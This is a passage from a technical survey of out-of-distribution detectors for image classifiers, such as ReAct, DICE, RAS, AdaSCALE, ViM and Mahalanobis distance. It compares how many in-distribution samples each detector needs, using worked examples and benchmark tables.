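1. Apply singular value decomposition to the weight matrix. This gives a set of perpendicular directions in activation space, each with a singular value that measures how strongly the weights respond to it.
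2. Keep the directions with the largest singular values, until they account for 90% of the total. These directions form the columns of a matrix *U*.
3. Rescale the input's activation vector to length 1.
4. Project the vector onto the subspace that *U* spans. The reconstruction error is the length of the part left over.

For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the subspace has at most ten dimensions out of 512. For a vector of length 1, the squared length of the projection and the squared error add up to 1, so a longer projection always means a smaller error. The detector can therefore use the length of the projection as its score.

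Suppose a network has three activations and *U* keeps the first two axes. After rescaling, an image with activations (3, 4, 1) has a projection of length 0.98 and one with (6, 0, 8) has a projection of length 0.60, so the first image gets the higher score. Without rescaling, the lengths would be 5 and 6, and the second image would get the higher score.

The paper is ambiguous about this step. Its pseudocode rescales the activations but then uses the original ones in the final formula. That formula gives a score that also increases with the size of the activations, so it is no longer equivalent to the reconstruction error.

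Wang and colleagues compared ClaFR with several detectors that use training data. ViM and NECO, for example, build their subspaces from training activations instead of weights.

| Detector | Training data in score | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, MobileNet | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClaFR | No | 89.2 | 83.6 | 96.3 | 82.8 |
| Energy | No | 85.0 | 75.1 | 95.1 | 77.7 |
| NECO | Yes | 86.8 | 80.2 | 96.0 | 82.3 |
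| ViM | Yes | 83.6 | 75.9 | 94.8 | 81.0 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | Yes | 83.5 | 81.9 | 95.6 | 80.6 |
| Mahalanobis distance | Yes | 61.5 | 45.9 | 76.3 | 70.4 |

*Average AUROC in %, recalculated from the results on individual OOD sets because some of the published averages don't match them.*

ClaFR has the highest average in every column, which is impressive for a detector that uses no ID data. It scores an image in about 0.012 milliseconds and needs 12 megabytes of storage, while nearest-neighbour distance takes 8.3 milliseconds and needs 20 gigabytes.

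The choice of networks may have helped ClaFR, however. Wang and colleagues trained the ResNet-50 and the CIFAR networks with contrastive losses, which pull activations from the same class together. This probably makes ID activations fit a small subspace better than in an ordinary network. On the MobileNet, a standard pretrained model, ClaFR still led, but it beat ASH's AUROC of 82.9% by less than a point. The ImageNet tests also left out SSB-hard and NINCO, the usual near-OOD sets.

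ClaFR's only setting is its cut-off, which defaults to 90%. Wang and colleagues found similar results for cut-offs between roughly 80% and 95%, so a user can reasonably keep the default and use the detector without any in-distribution samples.

### Separating decisive and insignificant directions

ClaFR measures only the size of the activation component outside its subspace. Zöngür, Hesse and Roth (2025) argue in *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that the component's direction is also informative. An ImageNet ResNet-50 has 2,048 activations but only 1,000 classes, so at least 1,048 perpendicular directions have no effect on any logit. Training for classification does little to constrain activations along these directions, and inputs can still differ along them.

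Their detector, ActSub, applies singular value decomposition to the weights and splits each activation vector in two. The decisive part contains the *k* directions that affect the logits most, and the insignificant part contains the rest. ActSub then combines two scores:

- It applies SCALE to the decisive part and computes the energy score.
- It compares the insignificant part with those of stored training images, and averages the cosine similarity over the closest matches.

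ActSub needs training data as well as the weights. Its second score uses stored activations from a random 10% of the training set, about 128,000 images for ImageNet. Zöngür and colleagues also use training activations to choose *k* so that the two parts have the same average length, and they use a validation set to balance the two scores. They acknowledge that relying on training data limits where the method can be used.

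Their results for separate parts of the detector show what the stored activations contribute. All the figures below are for ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

| Version | ID data in score | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCALE on all activations | None | 81.4% | 96.5% |
| Decisive part only | *k* | 84.9% | 93.6% |
| Insignificant part only | *k* and stored activations | 67.5% | 92.7% |
| Full ActSub | *k* and stored activations | 84.2% | 97.0% |
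| Decisive part only, with *k* set from the weights | None | 81.7% | 96.4% |

The improvement on near-OOD inputs comes entirely from the decisive part, which uses no stored activations. The stored activations mainly recover the far-OOD performance that this part loses.

The choice of *k* still matters. In the last row, the decisive part includes every direction that affects the logits at all, so *k* depends only on the weights, and almost all of the near-OOD improvement disappears. A small number of ID images might be enough to choose a better *k*, since that choice depends only on average lengths. Zöngür and colleagues tested smaller amounts of data only for the stored activations. Replacing these with cluster centres numbering 0.1% of the training set reduced AUROC by about 0.5 points on near-OOD sets and 0.1 points on far-OOD sets, but computing the centres still requires training data.

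The decomposition also helps SCALE on ViT-B/16, where ActSub raised the near-OOD AUROC from 59.0% to 77.1%. But GEN alone reaches 76.3% on the same network without any stored activations.

### Synthetic inputs

A user with no ID images can generate artificial inputs and run them through the network. Begon and Geurts did this to combine their scores into a single sum, which they call 1C-Sum. The scores have very different ranges, so those with the widest range would dominate a plain sum. The usual solution is to standardize each score with its mean and standard deviation on ID images. Begon and Geurts used images of uniform random noise instead:

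1C-Sum(*x*) = Σᵢ (*S*ᵢ(*x*) − *m*ᵢ) / *s*ᵢ

Here *m*ᵢ and *s*ᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of score *i* on the noise images. They left out the scores computed from raw pixels and ODIN, which is slow.

On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-50, 1C-Sum had an AUROC of 88.9% on Tiny ImageNet, 91.6% on LSUN and 97.8% on Gaussian noise, so including the batch normalization scores did little harm. Begon and Geurts tested nine pairings of network and dataset, and 1C-Sum had the best average rank of the sample-free scores in five of them and was within two places of the best in the other four.

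The noise only has to put the scores on comparable scales, and it doesn't otherwise resemble in-distribution data. On a DenseNet-121, the median 1C-Sum was 138.5 for CIFAR-10 test images and 96.9 for Tiny ImageNet, while the average for uniform noise is zero by construction. A user therefore couldn't set a sensible threshold from the noise scores.

Chen, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Out-of-distribution Examples via Class-conditional Impressions Reappearing*, generate more realistic inputs. Their detector, C2IR, uses the network to reconstruct images of each class:

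1. Start with an image of random noise and choose a target class.
2. Adjust the pixels so that the network predicts that class, and so that the mean and variance in each batch normalization layer match the stored running averages.
3. Repeat to make 2,500 images per class, and record a weighted average of their activations in each layer.
4. For a new input, find the predicted class and measure how far the input's average in each layer is from the recorded one. The score is minus a weighted sum of these distances.

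The weights also come from the synthetic images. C2IR gives more weight to channels and layers whose activations strongly affect the class's logit.

Unlike the running averages, the recorded activations are specific to a class. Chen and colleagues found that the recorded activations were closer to those of real CIFAR-10 images, and that C2IR worked better with them than with the running averages alone.

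On a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, C2IR's average AUROC over seven OOD sets was 97.5%, compared with 94.8% for the energy score and 93.7% for the maximum softmax probability. CIFAR-100 was the hardest of the seven, with an AUROC of 91.1%. At a threshold that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 images, C2IR accepted 41% of CIFAR-100 images and 5% of SVHN images. These results cover one network trained on one small dataset, so it is unclear how well the method would work on larger images or with more classes.

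The synthetic images are also poor replacements for ID data in other detectors. Chen and colleagues tried them in three detectors that normally learn from real training images, and tested each on three OOD sets. The average AUROCs were 46.1%, 65.4% and 87.1%, compared with 98.9% for C2IR. If the hospital reconstructed scans from its network, it could use them with a detector designed for such images but couldn't assume they would work as a calibration set for other detectors.

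## Activation percentiles and averages

Some detectors need real in-distribution images, but only to compute a few summary numbers, such as a percentile of the activations or an average for each unit (one of the *d* positions in the penultimate activation vector). The hospital could compute these numbers from its unlabelled scans.

### Capping large activations

ReAct replaces every penultimate-layer activation *a* with min(*a*, *c*), where the cap *c* is the same for all units. The last layer then computes the logits from the capped activations, and the score is usually the energy of those logits.

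Sun and colleagues designed the cap after comparing the average activation of each unit in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The averages were nearly the same across units for ImageNet images but varied much more for iNaturalist, a set of plant photographs, where some units had very large averages. A few large activations can produce a large logit, so that the network assigns high confidence to an image from an unknown class.

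Suppose a class has a weight of 1 for each of three units. An ID image with activations (0.9, 0.8, 0.7) gets a logit of 2.4, and an OOD image with activations (0.1, 6, 0.2) gets 6.3. Capping each activation at 1 leaves the first logit at 2.4 and lowers the second to 1.3.

The user sets the cap *c* by pooling the activations of all units across all ID images and taking a percentile. At the 90th percentile, 90% of ID activations are below the cap and stay unchanged. Sun and colleagues tried several percentiles on the ResNet-50.

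| Percentile | Cap *c* | FPR95 | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | – | 58.4 | 86.2 | 75.1 |
| 99 | 2.25 | 44.6 | 90.5 | 75.1 |
| 95 | 1.50 | 35.4 | 92.4 | 74.8 |
| 90 | 1.00 | 31.4 | 93.0 | 73.8 |
| 85 | 0.84 | 34.1 | 92.1 | 72.9 |
| 80 | 0.72 | 41.5 | 89.5 | 71.9 |
| 65 | 0.50 | 74.6 | 74.1 | 67.1 |

*FPR95 and AUROC are averages over four far-OOD sets. All columns except the first two are in %.*

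Capping lowers the classifier's accuracy slightly because it also changes some ID activations. The user can avoid this loss by using the capped activations only to compute the detection score and classifying accepted images with the original activations.

In the table, any cap from 0.84 to 1.50 keeps the FPR95 within about four points of the best result. A user can therefore estimate the cap from a small calibration set, as long as the set's 90th percentile falls between the true 85th and 95th percentiles.

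### How many images a percentile needs

A set of *n* images provides *n* × *d* activations for estimating one pooled percentile. A ResNet-50 has *d* = 2,048 units, so ten images give 20,480 values. If these values were independent, ten images would be more than enough.

Activations from the same image are usually correlated, however. One image may produce large activations in many units at once, and another may produce small ones throughout. In the extreme case, all of an image's activations would fall on the same side of the cap, and ten images would be worth only ten independent values. The effective sample size *m* therefore lies between *n* and *n* × *d*. The standard formula for samples that come in clusters is

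*m* = *nd* / (1 + (*d* − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between two activations from the same image. More exactly, it is the correlation between whether one activation exceeds the cap and whether the other does. For the 90th percentile, the typical error is about 30/√*m* percentile points.

| Calibration set | ρ = 1 | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 images | 9.5 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| 100 images | 3.0 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

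*Typical error of an estimated 90th percentile, in percentile points, with 2,048 activations per image.*

With a correlation of 0.05, ten images would usually put the cap between the 86th and 94th percentiles, a range over which ReAct works about equally well. With 100 images, even the worst case usually gives a cap between the 84th and 96th percentiles.

When activations are correlated, adding images helps much more than adding units. At ρ = 0.05, each image counts as about 20 independent values, whether the network has 512 units or 2,048.

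A user can estimate the error without knowing ρ by calculating the share of activations above the cap for each calibration image, then dividing the standard deviation of these shares by √*n*. If the shares have a standard deviation of 5 points, ten images give an error of about 1.6 points.

This calculation assumes that the images are independent draws from the ID distribution. Ten scans of the same patient would provide little more information than one, and ten scans of the same disease could give a cap that doesn't suit the other nine diseases.

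Estimating a separate percentile for each unit would take far more images, because each image gives only one value per unit. With ten images, the typical error for each unit's 90th percentile would be 9.5 points, however many units the network has. Higher percentiles would take even more images. In ResNet-50, a single image produces about 20 activations above the pooled 99th percentile, but a user would need about 100 images to expect one value above a particular unit's 99th percentile.

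### Average contributions

DICE removes weights from the last layer instead of capping activations. Sun and Li (2021), in *DICE*, observed that when a CIFAR-10 network is given an ID image, only some of the units contribute much to a class's logit. OOD images also activate many of the other units, whose contributions add noise to the logit. DICE tries to remove this noise by zeroing the weights that normally contribute little.

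The contribution of unit *j* to the logit of class *k* is the weight *w*ₖⱼ times the activation *a*ⱼ. DICE averages this product over ID images. Since the weight is the same for every image, it can move outside the average:

mean of (*w*ₖⱼ*a*ⱼ) = *w*ₖⱼ × mean of *a*ⱼ

The user therefore needs ID data only to calculate the mean activation of each unit. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, 2,048 means are enough to calculate all 2,048,000 average contributions. The images don't need labels, because each mean is taken over all classes.

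The table below shows a small example with three units and two classes.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean activation | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Weights for class A | 1 | −1 | 3 |
| Average contributions to class A | 2 | −1 | 1.5 |
| Weights for class B | 0.5 | 3 | −1 |
| Average contributions to class B | 1 | 3 | −0.5 |

If DICE keeps half of the weights, it keeps those with contributions of 3, 2 and 1.5. The weights for class A become (1, 0, 3) and those for class B become (0, 3, 0). DICE then computes the energy score from the new logits.

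On ImageNet, DICE lowered the average FPR95 from 58.4% with the energy score to 34.8%, using the same network and OOD sets as in the ReAct table. Combining DICE with ReAct lowered it to 27.3%. On a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, DICE lowered the FPR95 from 68.5% to 49.7%.

Sun and Li estimated the means from the entire ImageNet training set, but judging by the formula, a much smaller sample could work, because an error in a mean matters only if it moves a weight across the cut-off between kept and removed weights. Still, DICE probably needs more images than ReAct, because it can't pool values from different units. If a unit responds to only one of ImageNet's thousand classes, a sample of 100 images may not include that class. The unit's estimated mean would then be too low, and DICE might remove a weight that the class depends on.

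### Typical ranges and interval averages

Several later methods use more of the activation distribution than a single cap. *AdaSCALE* (Regmi, 2026) describes BATS as aligning activations with their typical sets, so BATS has to estimate which values are typical of ID data. A related method, LAPS, accounts for differences between channels. Estimating a separate range for each channel would need more images than estimating one range for all of them.

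VRA has two cut-offs. The version that Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested in *Towards Optimal Feature-Shaping Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection* sets activations below the lower cut-off to zero and caps those above the upper one. If a user sets both cut-offs at percentiles of the pooled activations, both come from the same list, so the second requires few extra images.

The lower cut-off can make detection much worse, though. VRA's average AUROC was higher than ReAct's on ResNet-50 (88.6% versus 86.5%) but far lower on ViT-B/16 (35.7% versus 76.9%). The main difference between the two methods is that VRA sets low activations to zero. ASH, which also fails on this transformer, does the same. Zhao and colleagues took the settings from the original papers, so cut-offs that didn't suit the network may have made the result worse.

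Zhao and colleagues' own method, OptFS, estimates how much activations of different sizes contribute to the network's confidence. It works as follows:

1. Find the 0.1 and 99.9 percentiles of the pooled ID activations, and divide the range between them into 100 equal intervals.
2. For each ID image, take the class with the largest logit. Within each interval, add up the contributions that activations make to that logit.
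3. Average these sums over the ID images, and rescale the 100 averages so that the vector they form has length 10.
4. For a new input, multiply each activation by the number for its interval, then compute a score from the resulting logits.

OptFS uses larger multipliers for activations in the intervals that usually raise the largest logit for ID images. In intervals that usually lower that logit, the multiplier is negative and reverses the sign of the activations. OptFS doesn't need labels, because the network's prediction determines which weights to use.

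The method needs two percentiles and 100 averages, one per interval, but most of the improvement remains with ten intervals or fewer. The outer percentiles are extreme, but they are computed from pooled activations, so even a single ResNet-50 image has about two activations above the 99.9th percentile.

In theory, the best multipliers depend on the difference between the ID averages and the corresponding OOD averages. Zhao and colleagues argue that a user can ignore the OOD averages because, as a vector, they usually point in nearly the same direction as the ID averages. Subtracting them would then change the length of the result but not its direction, and the method rescales the length anyway.

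To check this, they also calculated multipliers using images from each of eight OOD sets. For seven sets, the AUROC differed by less than half a point from the AUROC with only ID data. For ImageNet-O, a particularly hard set, using OOD images raised the AUROC from 59.3% to 70.2%. ImageNet-O's averages were almost as large as the ID ones, so the small difference in direction had a much larger effect.

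Across eight ImageNet networks, including transformers, OptFS with the energy score had an average AUROC of 83.0%, compared with 81.3% for ReAct and 74.4% for the plain energy score. On CIFAR-10, it averaged 87.7%, below the plain energy score's 91.2%.

### Averages by rank

Ranked Activation Shift (RAS), from Guglielmo and Masana, averages activations by rank instead of by unit. It sorts the activations of each ID image from largest to smallest, then averages the largest values across images, the second-largest values, and so on. This gives a reference profile of *d* numbers. RAS then replaces a new input's largest activation with the first number in the profile, its second-largest with the second, and so on.

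For example, suppose two ID images have activations (5, 1, 3) and (2, 6, 1). Sorting gives (5, 3, 1) and (6, 2, 1), and averaging them position by position gives the profile (5.5, 2.5, 1). A new input with activations (0.5, 9, 4) becomes (1, 5.5, 2.5). An input with (0.1, 0.3, 0.2) becomes the same vector, because its activations have the same order.

After this step, every input has the same set of activation values, and only their positions differ. The energy score can therefore depend on which units are most active but not on how large the original activations were.

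This helps mainly by making the scores less variable. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, RAS reduced the standard deviation of the energy scores from 4.4 to 3.1 for ID images and from 2.5 to 1.9 for OOD images, so the two groups overlapped less even though the gap between their averages shrank slightly, from 4.9 to 4.4. The AUROC rose by 2.9 points.

RAS lowers some activations and raises others, while ReAct only lowers them. When Guglielmo and Masana tested lowering and raising separately on ImageNet, each improved AUROC by about two points. On CIFAR-10, lowering alone improved it by 1.5 points and the full method by only 0.2, so doing both isn't always best.

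RAS can beat the energy score with a profile built from only a few images, whether or not they come from the training set. Guglielmo and Masana tested this on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The ImageNet result is more informative because, with the full training set, RAS beats the energy score by 2.5 AUROC points on ImageNet but by only 0.2 on CIFAR-10.

It makes sense that few images are enough, because every image contributes to every part of the profile. Each image has a largest activation, a second-largest and so on, regardless of its class. By contrast, a unit that responds to only one class may be inactive throughout a calibration set, which is a problem for DICE. The values in the middle of the ranking should also vary less between images than a single unit's activations. Since every new input receives the same profile, a small error in the profile tends to shift ID and OOD scores together.

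A more detailed profile doesn't seem to help. Guglielmo and Masana tried a separate profile for each ImageNet class, chosen by the network's prediction, and found no improvement. This is fortunate for users with little data, who would have only a few images per class.

### Comparing an input's stability with ID images

SCALE uses the same percentile *p* to compute every input's scaling factor. AdaSCALE chooses *p* separately for each input, based on how much the input's largest activations change when the image changes slightly. Regmi found that these activations change more for OOD images than for ID images.

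The method has five steps:

1. Select the 5% of pixel values that affect the predicted class's logit least. Shift each by a fixed amount, and run the altered image through the network.
2. Add up the absolute changes in the largest 1% of the original activations. Call this sum *Q*.
3. Multiply *Q* by 10, and add the altered values of the largest 5% of activations. Call the result *Q*′.
4. Compute *F*, the share of ID calibration images whose *Q*′ is no larger than the input's.
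5. Set *p* = *p*_min + (1 − *F*)(*p*_max − *p*_min), and apply SCALE with this percentile.

The added term in the third step tends to be higher for ID images, so it partly offsets *Q*. Regmi includes it because *Q* alone can produce extreme scaling factors that hide the information in the logits.

Only the fourth step uses ID data. On ResNet-50, *p*_min is 80 and *p*_max is 85. If an input has a larger *Q*′ than eight of ten calibration images, *F* is 0.8 and the percentile *p* is 81. If its *Q*′ is larger than only two of the ten, *p* is 84. A higher *p* gives a larger scaling factor, so AdaSCALE raises the score more for inputs whose activations are stable.

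Regmi tested calibration sets of four sizes on this network.

| ID images | Near-OOD FPR95 | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD FPR95 | Far-OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59.69 | 78.52 | 18.25 | 96.03 |
| 100 | 59.05 | 78.92 | 17.79 | 96.13 |
| 1,000 | 58.99 | 78.95 | 17.86 | 96.13 |
| 5,000 | 58.97 | 78.98 | 17.84 | 96.14 |

*All results in %. The near-OOD sets include ImageNet-O, which makes them harder than the usual two.*

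On the same near-OOD sets, SCALE had an FPR95 of 67.76%. Ten ID images therefore provided more than 90% of the improvement that 5,000 images did.

The narrow range of *p* helps explain this result. With ten images, the typical error in *F* is at most 0.16, which changes *p* by at most 0.8 points when *p* can vary by only five. On EfficientNetV2-L, Regmi's range runs from 60 to 99, so the same error could change *p* by about six points. Ten images may therefore be too few for some networks, and the experiment covers only ResNet-50. Regmi also gives only one result for each sample size, without showing how much it varies between different sets of ten images.

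AdaSCALE takes 2.9 times as long as SCALE, mostly because it computes gradients to choose the pixels. Choosing them at random reduces this to 1.6 times and works almost as well, with a near-OOD FPR95 of 60.0% instead of 59.0%.

### Samples for tuning

A detector that needs only ten images to compute its statistic may need other data to choose its settings. Regmi chose five of AdaSCALE's settings in one search on ResNet-50 and reused them for other networks, but tuned *p*_min and *p*_max for each network. On ResNet-50, raising *p*_max from 85 to 95 increases the near-OOD FPR95 from 59.0% to 78.8%. Reducing the calibration set from 5,000 images to ten increases it by only 0.7 points.

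Regmi also tried fixing *p*_min at 60 and tuning only *p*_max. Across eight ImageNet networks, this raised the average near-OOD FPR95 by just 1.1 points, to 62.3%. A user would still have to choose *p*_max and couldn't tell from ID images alone which value best separates ID from OOD images.

ReAct has a similar problem. Ten images may be enough to estimate the 90th percentile well, but not to show that it is the right percentile to use. Sun and colleagues chose it for ImageNet using noise images as OOD data. They then used it on other networks without further tuning, and the FPR95 fell from 62.4% to 45.0% on an ImageNet MobileNet and from 71.9% to 59.6% on a CIFAR-100 ResNet-18.

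The choice of cap may also explain a large disagreement about ReAct on CIFAR-10. Sun and Li report an AUROC of 95.0% on a DenseNet, while Zhao and colleagues report 76.5% on a DenseNet that Sun and Li supplied. The OOD sets differed, but the energy score did about equally well in both papers (94.6% and 93.5%), so the two teams probably used different caps. If so, an unsuitable cap lowered AUROC much more than sampling error from a small calibration set is likely to.

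RAS has no settings to tune, which makes its results easier to reproduce. Guglielmo and Masana compared it with the other detectors on the same eight dataset-network pairings they had used to test ASH and SCALE.

| Dataset and network | Energy | DICE | ReAct | RAS | AdaSCALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 90.0 | 82.3 | 89.3 | 90.2 | 86.7 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 80.2 | 79.8 | 80.5 | 82.1 | 81.6 |
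| ImageNet-200, ResNet-18 | 87.5 | 87.2 | 88.1 | 89.5 | 90.8 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 84.0 | 83.8 | 87.2 | 86.6 | 91.6 |
| ImageNet, EfficientNet-B0 | 76.8 | 43.3 | 84.3 | 83.8 | 84.6 |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-T | 69.4 | 57.8 | 77.9 | 83.3 | 84.3 |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B | 59.4 | 58.1 | 80.9 | 84.9 | 85.8 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 72.4 | 75.5 | 79.1 | 81.5 | 82.4 |

*Average AUROC over near-OOD and far-OOD sets, in %. AdaSCALE is the version that scales activations.*

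ReAct, RAS and AdaSCALE beat the energy score by about 7 to 26 points on the last four networks, which have negative activations. ASH and SCALE mostly do worse than the energy score on these networks, so a few numbers from ID data can make a large difference. DICE is much less reliable. On ResNet-50, it no longer improves on the energy score, perhaps because this comparison includes near-OOD sets and Sun and Li's did not.

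AdaSCALE has the highest AUROC on six of the eight pairings, but falls below the energy score on CIFAR-10. Regmi found that AdaSCALE slightly improved on the energy score on CIFAR-10 with two other networks, so the result may depend on the network. RAS beats the energy score on all eight pairings and has a lower FPR95 than AdaSCALE on six of them. ReAct and DICE, like ASH and SCALE, had the advantage of tuning on held-out OOD images. RAS is easier to set up than AdaSCALE or ReAct for the hospital, which has unlabelled scans of its ten diseases but no collection of OOD scans.

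## Class means, covariances and subspaces

Percentiles and averages describe activations one unit or one rank at a time. Detectors in the third grade also use how activations vary together. They estimate which region of the *d*-dimensional activation space ID inputs occupy and score a new input by its distance from that region. This requires estimating far more numbers than a cap or a profile does, and most versions need labels, so it matters to the hospital whether a version needs 50 scans per disease or 5,000.

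### The Mahalanobis detector

The standard detector of this kind comes from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. In its basic form, it works as follows:

1. Compute the mean activation vector μ_c of each class from labelled ID samples.
2. Subtract from every sample the mean of its own class, and compute the covariance matrix Σ of the remainders. All classes share this one matrix.
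3. For a new input, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance to each class mean: *D*_c² = (*a* − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*a* − μ_c).
4. The score is minus the smallest of these distances.

Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ measures distance in each direction relative to the ID spread in that direction. Suppose a network has two activations, each with a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. Two inputs that differ from their class mean by (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at the same Euclidean distance from it. The squared Mahalanobis distance is 1.05 for the first, which follows the correlation, and 20 for the second, which goes against it.

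Lee and colleagues justify the method with a result from statistics. If each class's activations are Gaussian and all classes share a covariance, the probability of each class given the activations has exactly the form of a softmax classifier. They infer that the activations of a softmax classifier might be Gaussian too. The inference is weak because a softmax classifier can also fit activations with other distributions.

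On a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, the basic score had an AUROC of 93.9% against SVHN, compared with 89.9% for the maximum softmax probability. Lee and colleagues raised it to 99.1% by shifting the pixels, much as ODIN does, and combining distances from several layers. They tuned these additions on a validation set of ID and OOD images. When they tuned on deliberately altered ID images instead, the AUROC of a CIFAR-100 ResNet against SVHN fell from 98.4% to 84.4%. Most later work drops both additions and uses only the penultimate layer, so there is nothing to tune.

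### Relative distance and normalized length

Relative Mahalanobis distance, which Ren and colleagues proposed in 2021 for near-OOD inputs, also fits a single Gaussian to all the ID samples. The score is the squared distance to this overall Gaussian minus the squared distance to the nearest class.

If the user computes the within-class and overall covariances from the same samples, the relative score depends on only C − 1 combinations of the activations, where C is the number of classes. This is because the overall covariance equals the shared within-class covariance plus the covariance of the class means, and C class means vary in at most C − 1 directions. For ten classes and 512 activations, the score uses only the nine combinations that best separate the classes.

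This could help with near-OOD inputs, which often differ from ID inputs in the features that distinguish the classes. But the score misses differences in other features. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) reports results for one ImageNet ResNet-50 that fit this explanation. The relative version lowered the FPR95 on NINCO, a near-OOD set, from 69.9% to 58.2%, but raised the average FPR95 over five OOD sets from 49.5% to 62.5%.

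Müller and Hein's own method changes the activations instead. They noticed that plain Mahalanobis distance did much worse on some accurate networks than on less accurate ones. Its FPR95 on NINCO was 58.2% with a SwinV2-B transformer that had 87.1% accuracy, but 31.3% with a ViT-B/16 that had 84.5% accuracy. In the SwinV2-B, the length of the activation vector varied far more, both between and within classes, than it would under a Gaussian model with a shared covariance. Inputs with short vectors got high scores whether they were ID or OOD, so the detector accepted many OOD images as ID.

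Mahalanobis++ divides each activation vector by its length, both when estimating the means and covariance and when scoring. This needs no extra ID data and lowered the SwinV2-B's FPR95 on NINCO to 31.3%. Müller and Hein also tried 17 kinds of simple synthetic image, such as noise and plain colours. On this network, the unnormalized distance accepted more than 10% of the images as ID for ten of the kinds, while the normalized distance did so for none.

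They then compared detectors on 44 ImageNet networks.

| Detector | Five OOD sets | NINCO only |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 52.7 | 58.9 |
| Energy | 53.0 | 58.6 |
| GEN | 43.6 | 52.0 |
| ViM | 41.9 | 54.9 |
| Mahalanobis | 42.5 | 53.8 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 41.8 | 49.2 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 34.9 | 42.9 |
| Relative Mahalanobis, normalized | 38.9 | 43.2 |

*FPR95 in %, averaged over 44 networks.*

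Normalization improved the plain distance on 41 of the 44 networks. The largest gain was on a ResNet-50 trained with a contrastive loss, where the FPR95 fell from 95.5% to 44.5%. Wang and colleagues also used a contrastively trained ResNet-50 to compare ClaFR with Mahalanobis distance, so the AUROC they report for the distance (61.5%) may be so low largely because the activations were unnormalized.

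The ordinary ResNet-50 was one of the three exceptions. Guglielmo and Masana list its FPR95 as 49.5% without normalization and 52.0% with it. They got 48.9% by replacing the activations with their ranked ID profile before computing the distance. The profile made a much larger difference on a CIFAR-100 ResNet-18, where the FPR95 was 50.0% with the profile and 72.9% with Mahalanobis++.

### A subspace without labels

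ViM (virtual-logit matching) needs ID activations but not their classes. The user finds the directions in which ID activations vary most and keeps the leading ones as a principal subspace. For a new input, ViM takes the part of the activation vector outside this subspace, called the residual, and computes

*S*(*x*) = energy score − α × length of the residual

The factor α, which also comes from ID data, puts the residual on the same scale as the logits. For example, suppose the subspace consists of the first two of three axes and α is 0.5. Two inputs with activations of (3, 4, 1) and (6, 0, 8), each with an energy score of 5, then get ViM scores of 4.5 and 1.

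Unlike ClaFR's subspace, ViM's can capture patterns in ID activations that the classifier's weights ignore, at the price of collecting the activations.

The training set isn't essential for this. Guglielmo and Masana lacked some of the training data and fitted ViM to evaluation data instead. ViM's AUROC was slightly higher than the energy score's on CIFAR-10 (90.6% compared with 90.0%) but lower on CIFAR-100 (75.3% compared with 80.2%).

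### Counting the estimates

The table below shows the number of distinct values each detector estimates for a network with 512 activations and ten classes. The covariance matrix of *d* activations is symmetric, so it contains *d*(*d* + 1)/2 distinct values, or 131,328 here.

| Detector | What it estimates | Distinct numbers | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance to class means | Means | 5,120 | Yes |
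| Diagonal covariance | Means, one variance per unit | 5,632 | Yes |
| Mahalanobis, Mahalanobis++ | Means, shared covariance | 136,448 | Yes |
| Relative Mahalanobis | The same, plus class proportions | 136,458 | Yes |
| ViM with 256 directions | Subspace, α | 131,073 | No |

Relative Mahalanobis distance adds almost nothing because the user can calculate the overall mean and covariance from the class statistics.

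A user with unlabelled images can fit a single Gaussian to all of them, as *COMBOOD* (Rajasekaran, Sajol and colleagues, 2026) does. The paper describes its method as unsupervised, but its pseudocode first discards training images that the network misclassifies, which requires labels. The user can also treat the network's predictions as labels. This should work well if the network is accurate on the calibration images, although each misclassified image is counted in the wrong class mean.

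### What happens to distances when samples are few

Under Gaussian assumptions, the effect of a small calibration set has an exact formula. Suppose the activations in every class have the same covariance Σ, and the user has *n* labelled samples from each of C classes, so N = *n*C in total. Estimating the means uses up C degrees of freedom and leaves *v* = N − C for the covariance. Two errors then increase the distance of a new ID input from its own class:

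- The estimated mean has a random error with covariance Σ/*n*. The difference between the new input and the estimated mean therefore has covariance (1 + 1/*n*)Σ.
- Inverting an estimated covariance gives values that are too large on average. For Gaussian data, the expected inverse is *v*/(*v* − *d* − 1) times the true inverse.

Because these errors are independent, the expected squared distance is

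*d* (1 + 1/*n*) × *v*/(*v* − *d* − 1)

With the true mean and covariance, it would be *d*. The formula assumes that the user computes the covariance by dividing the sum of products by *v*. Lee and colleagues divide by N instead, which multiplies every distance by a further N/*v*.

The images used for fitting have an average squared distance of *d*(1 − 1/*n*), whatever their distribution, because the covariance is estimated from these same images. With few samples, they appear closer to their class means than new images from the same classes do.

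| Samples per class | *v* | Average for fitting images | Average for new ID images | New ID images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 49,990 | 512 | 517 | 93% |
| 1,000 | 9,990 | 511 | 540 | 75% |
| 500 | 4,990 | 511 | 572 | 40% |
| 200 | 1,990 | 509 | 693 | Under 1% |
| 100 | 990 | 507 | 1,073 | Under 1% |
| 50 | 490 | – | – | – |

*Squared distances to the correct class mean for 512 activations and ten classes. The last column uses a threshold that accepts 95% of the fitting images, and is approximate.*

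With 50 samples per class, *v* is smaller than *d*, so the samples have no variance in some directions and the matrix has no inverse. If all classes are the same size, each needs at least 53 samples for the matrix to have an inverse.

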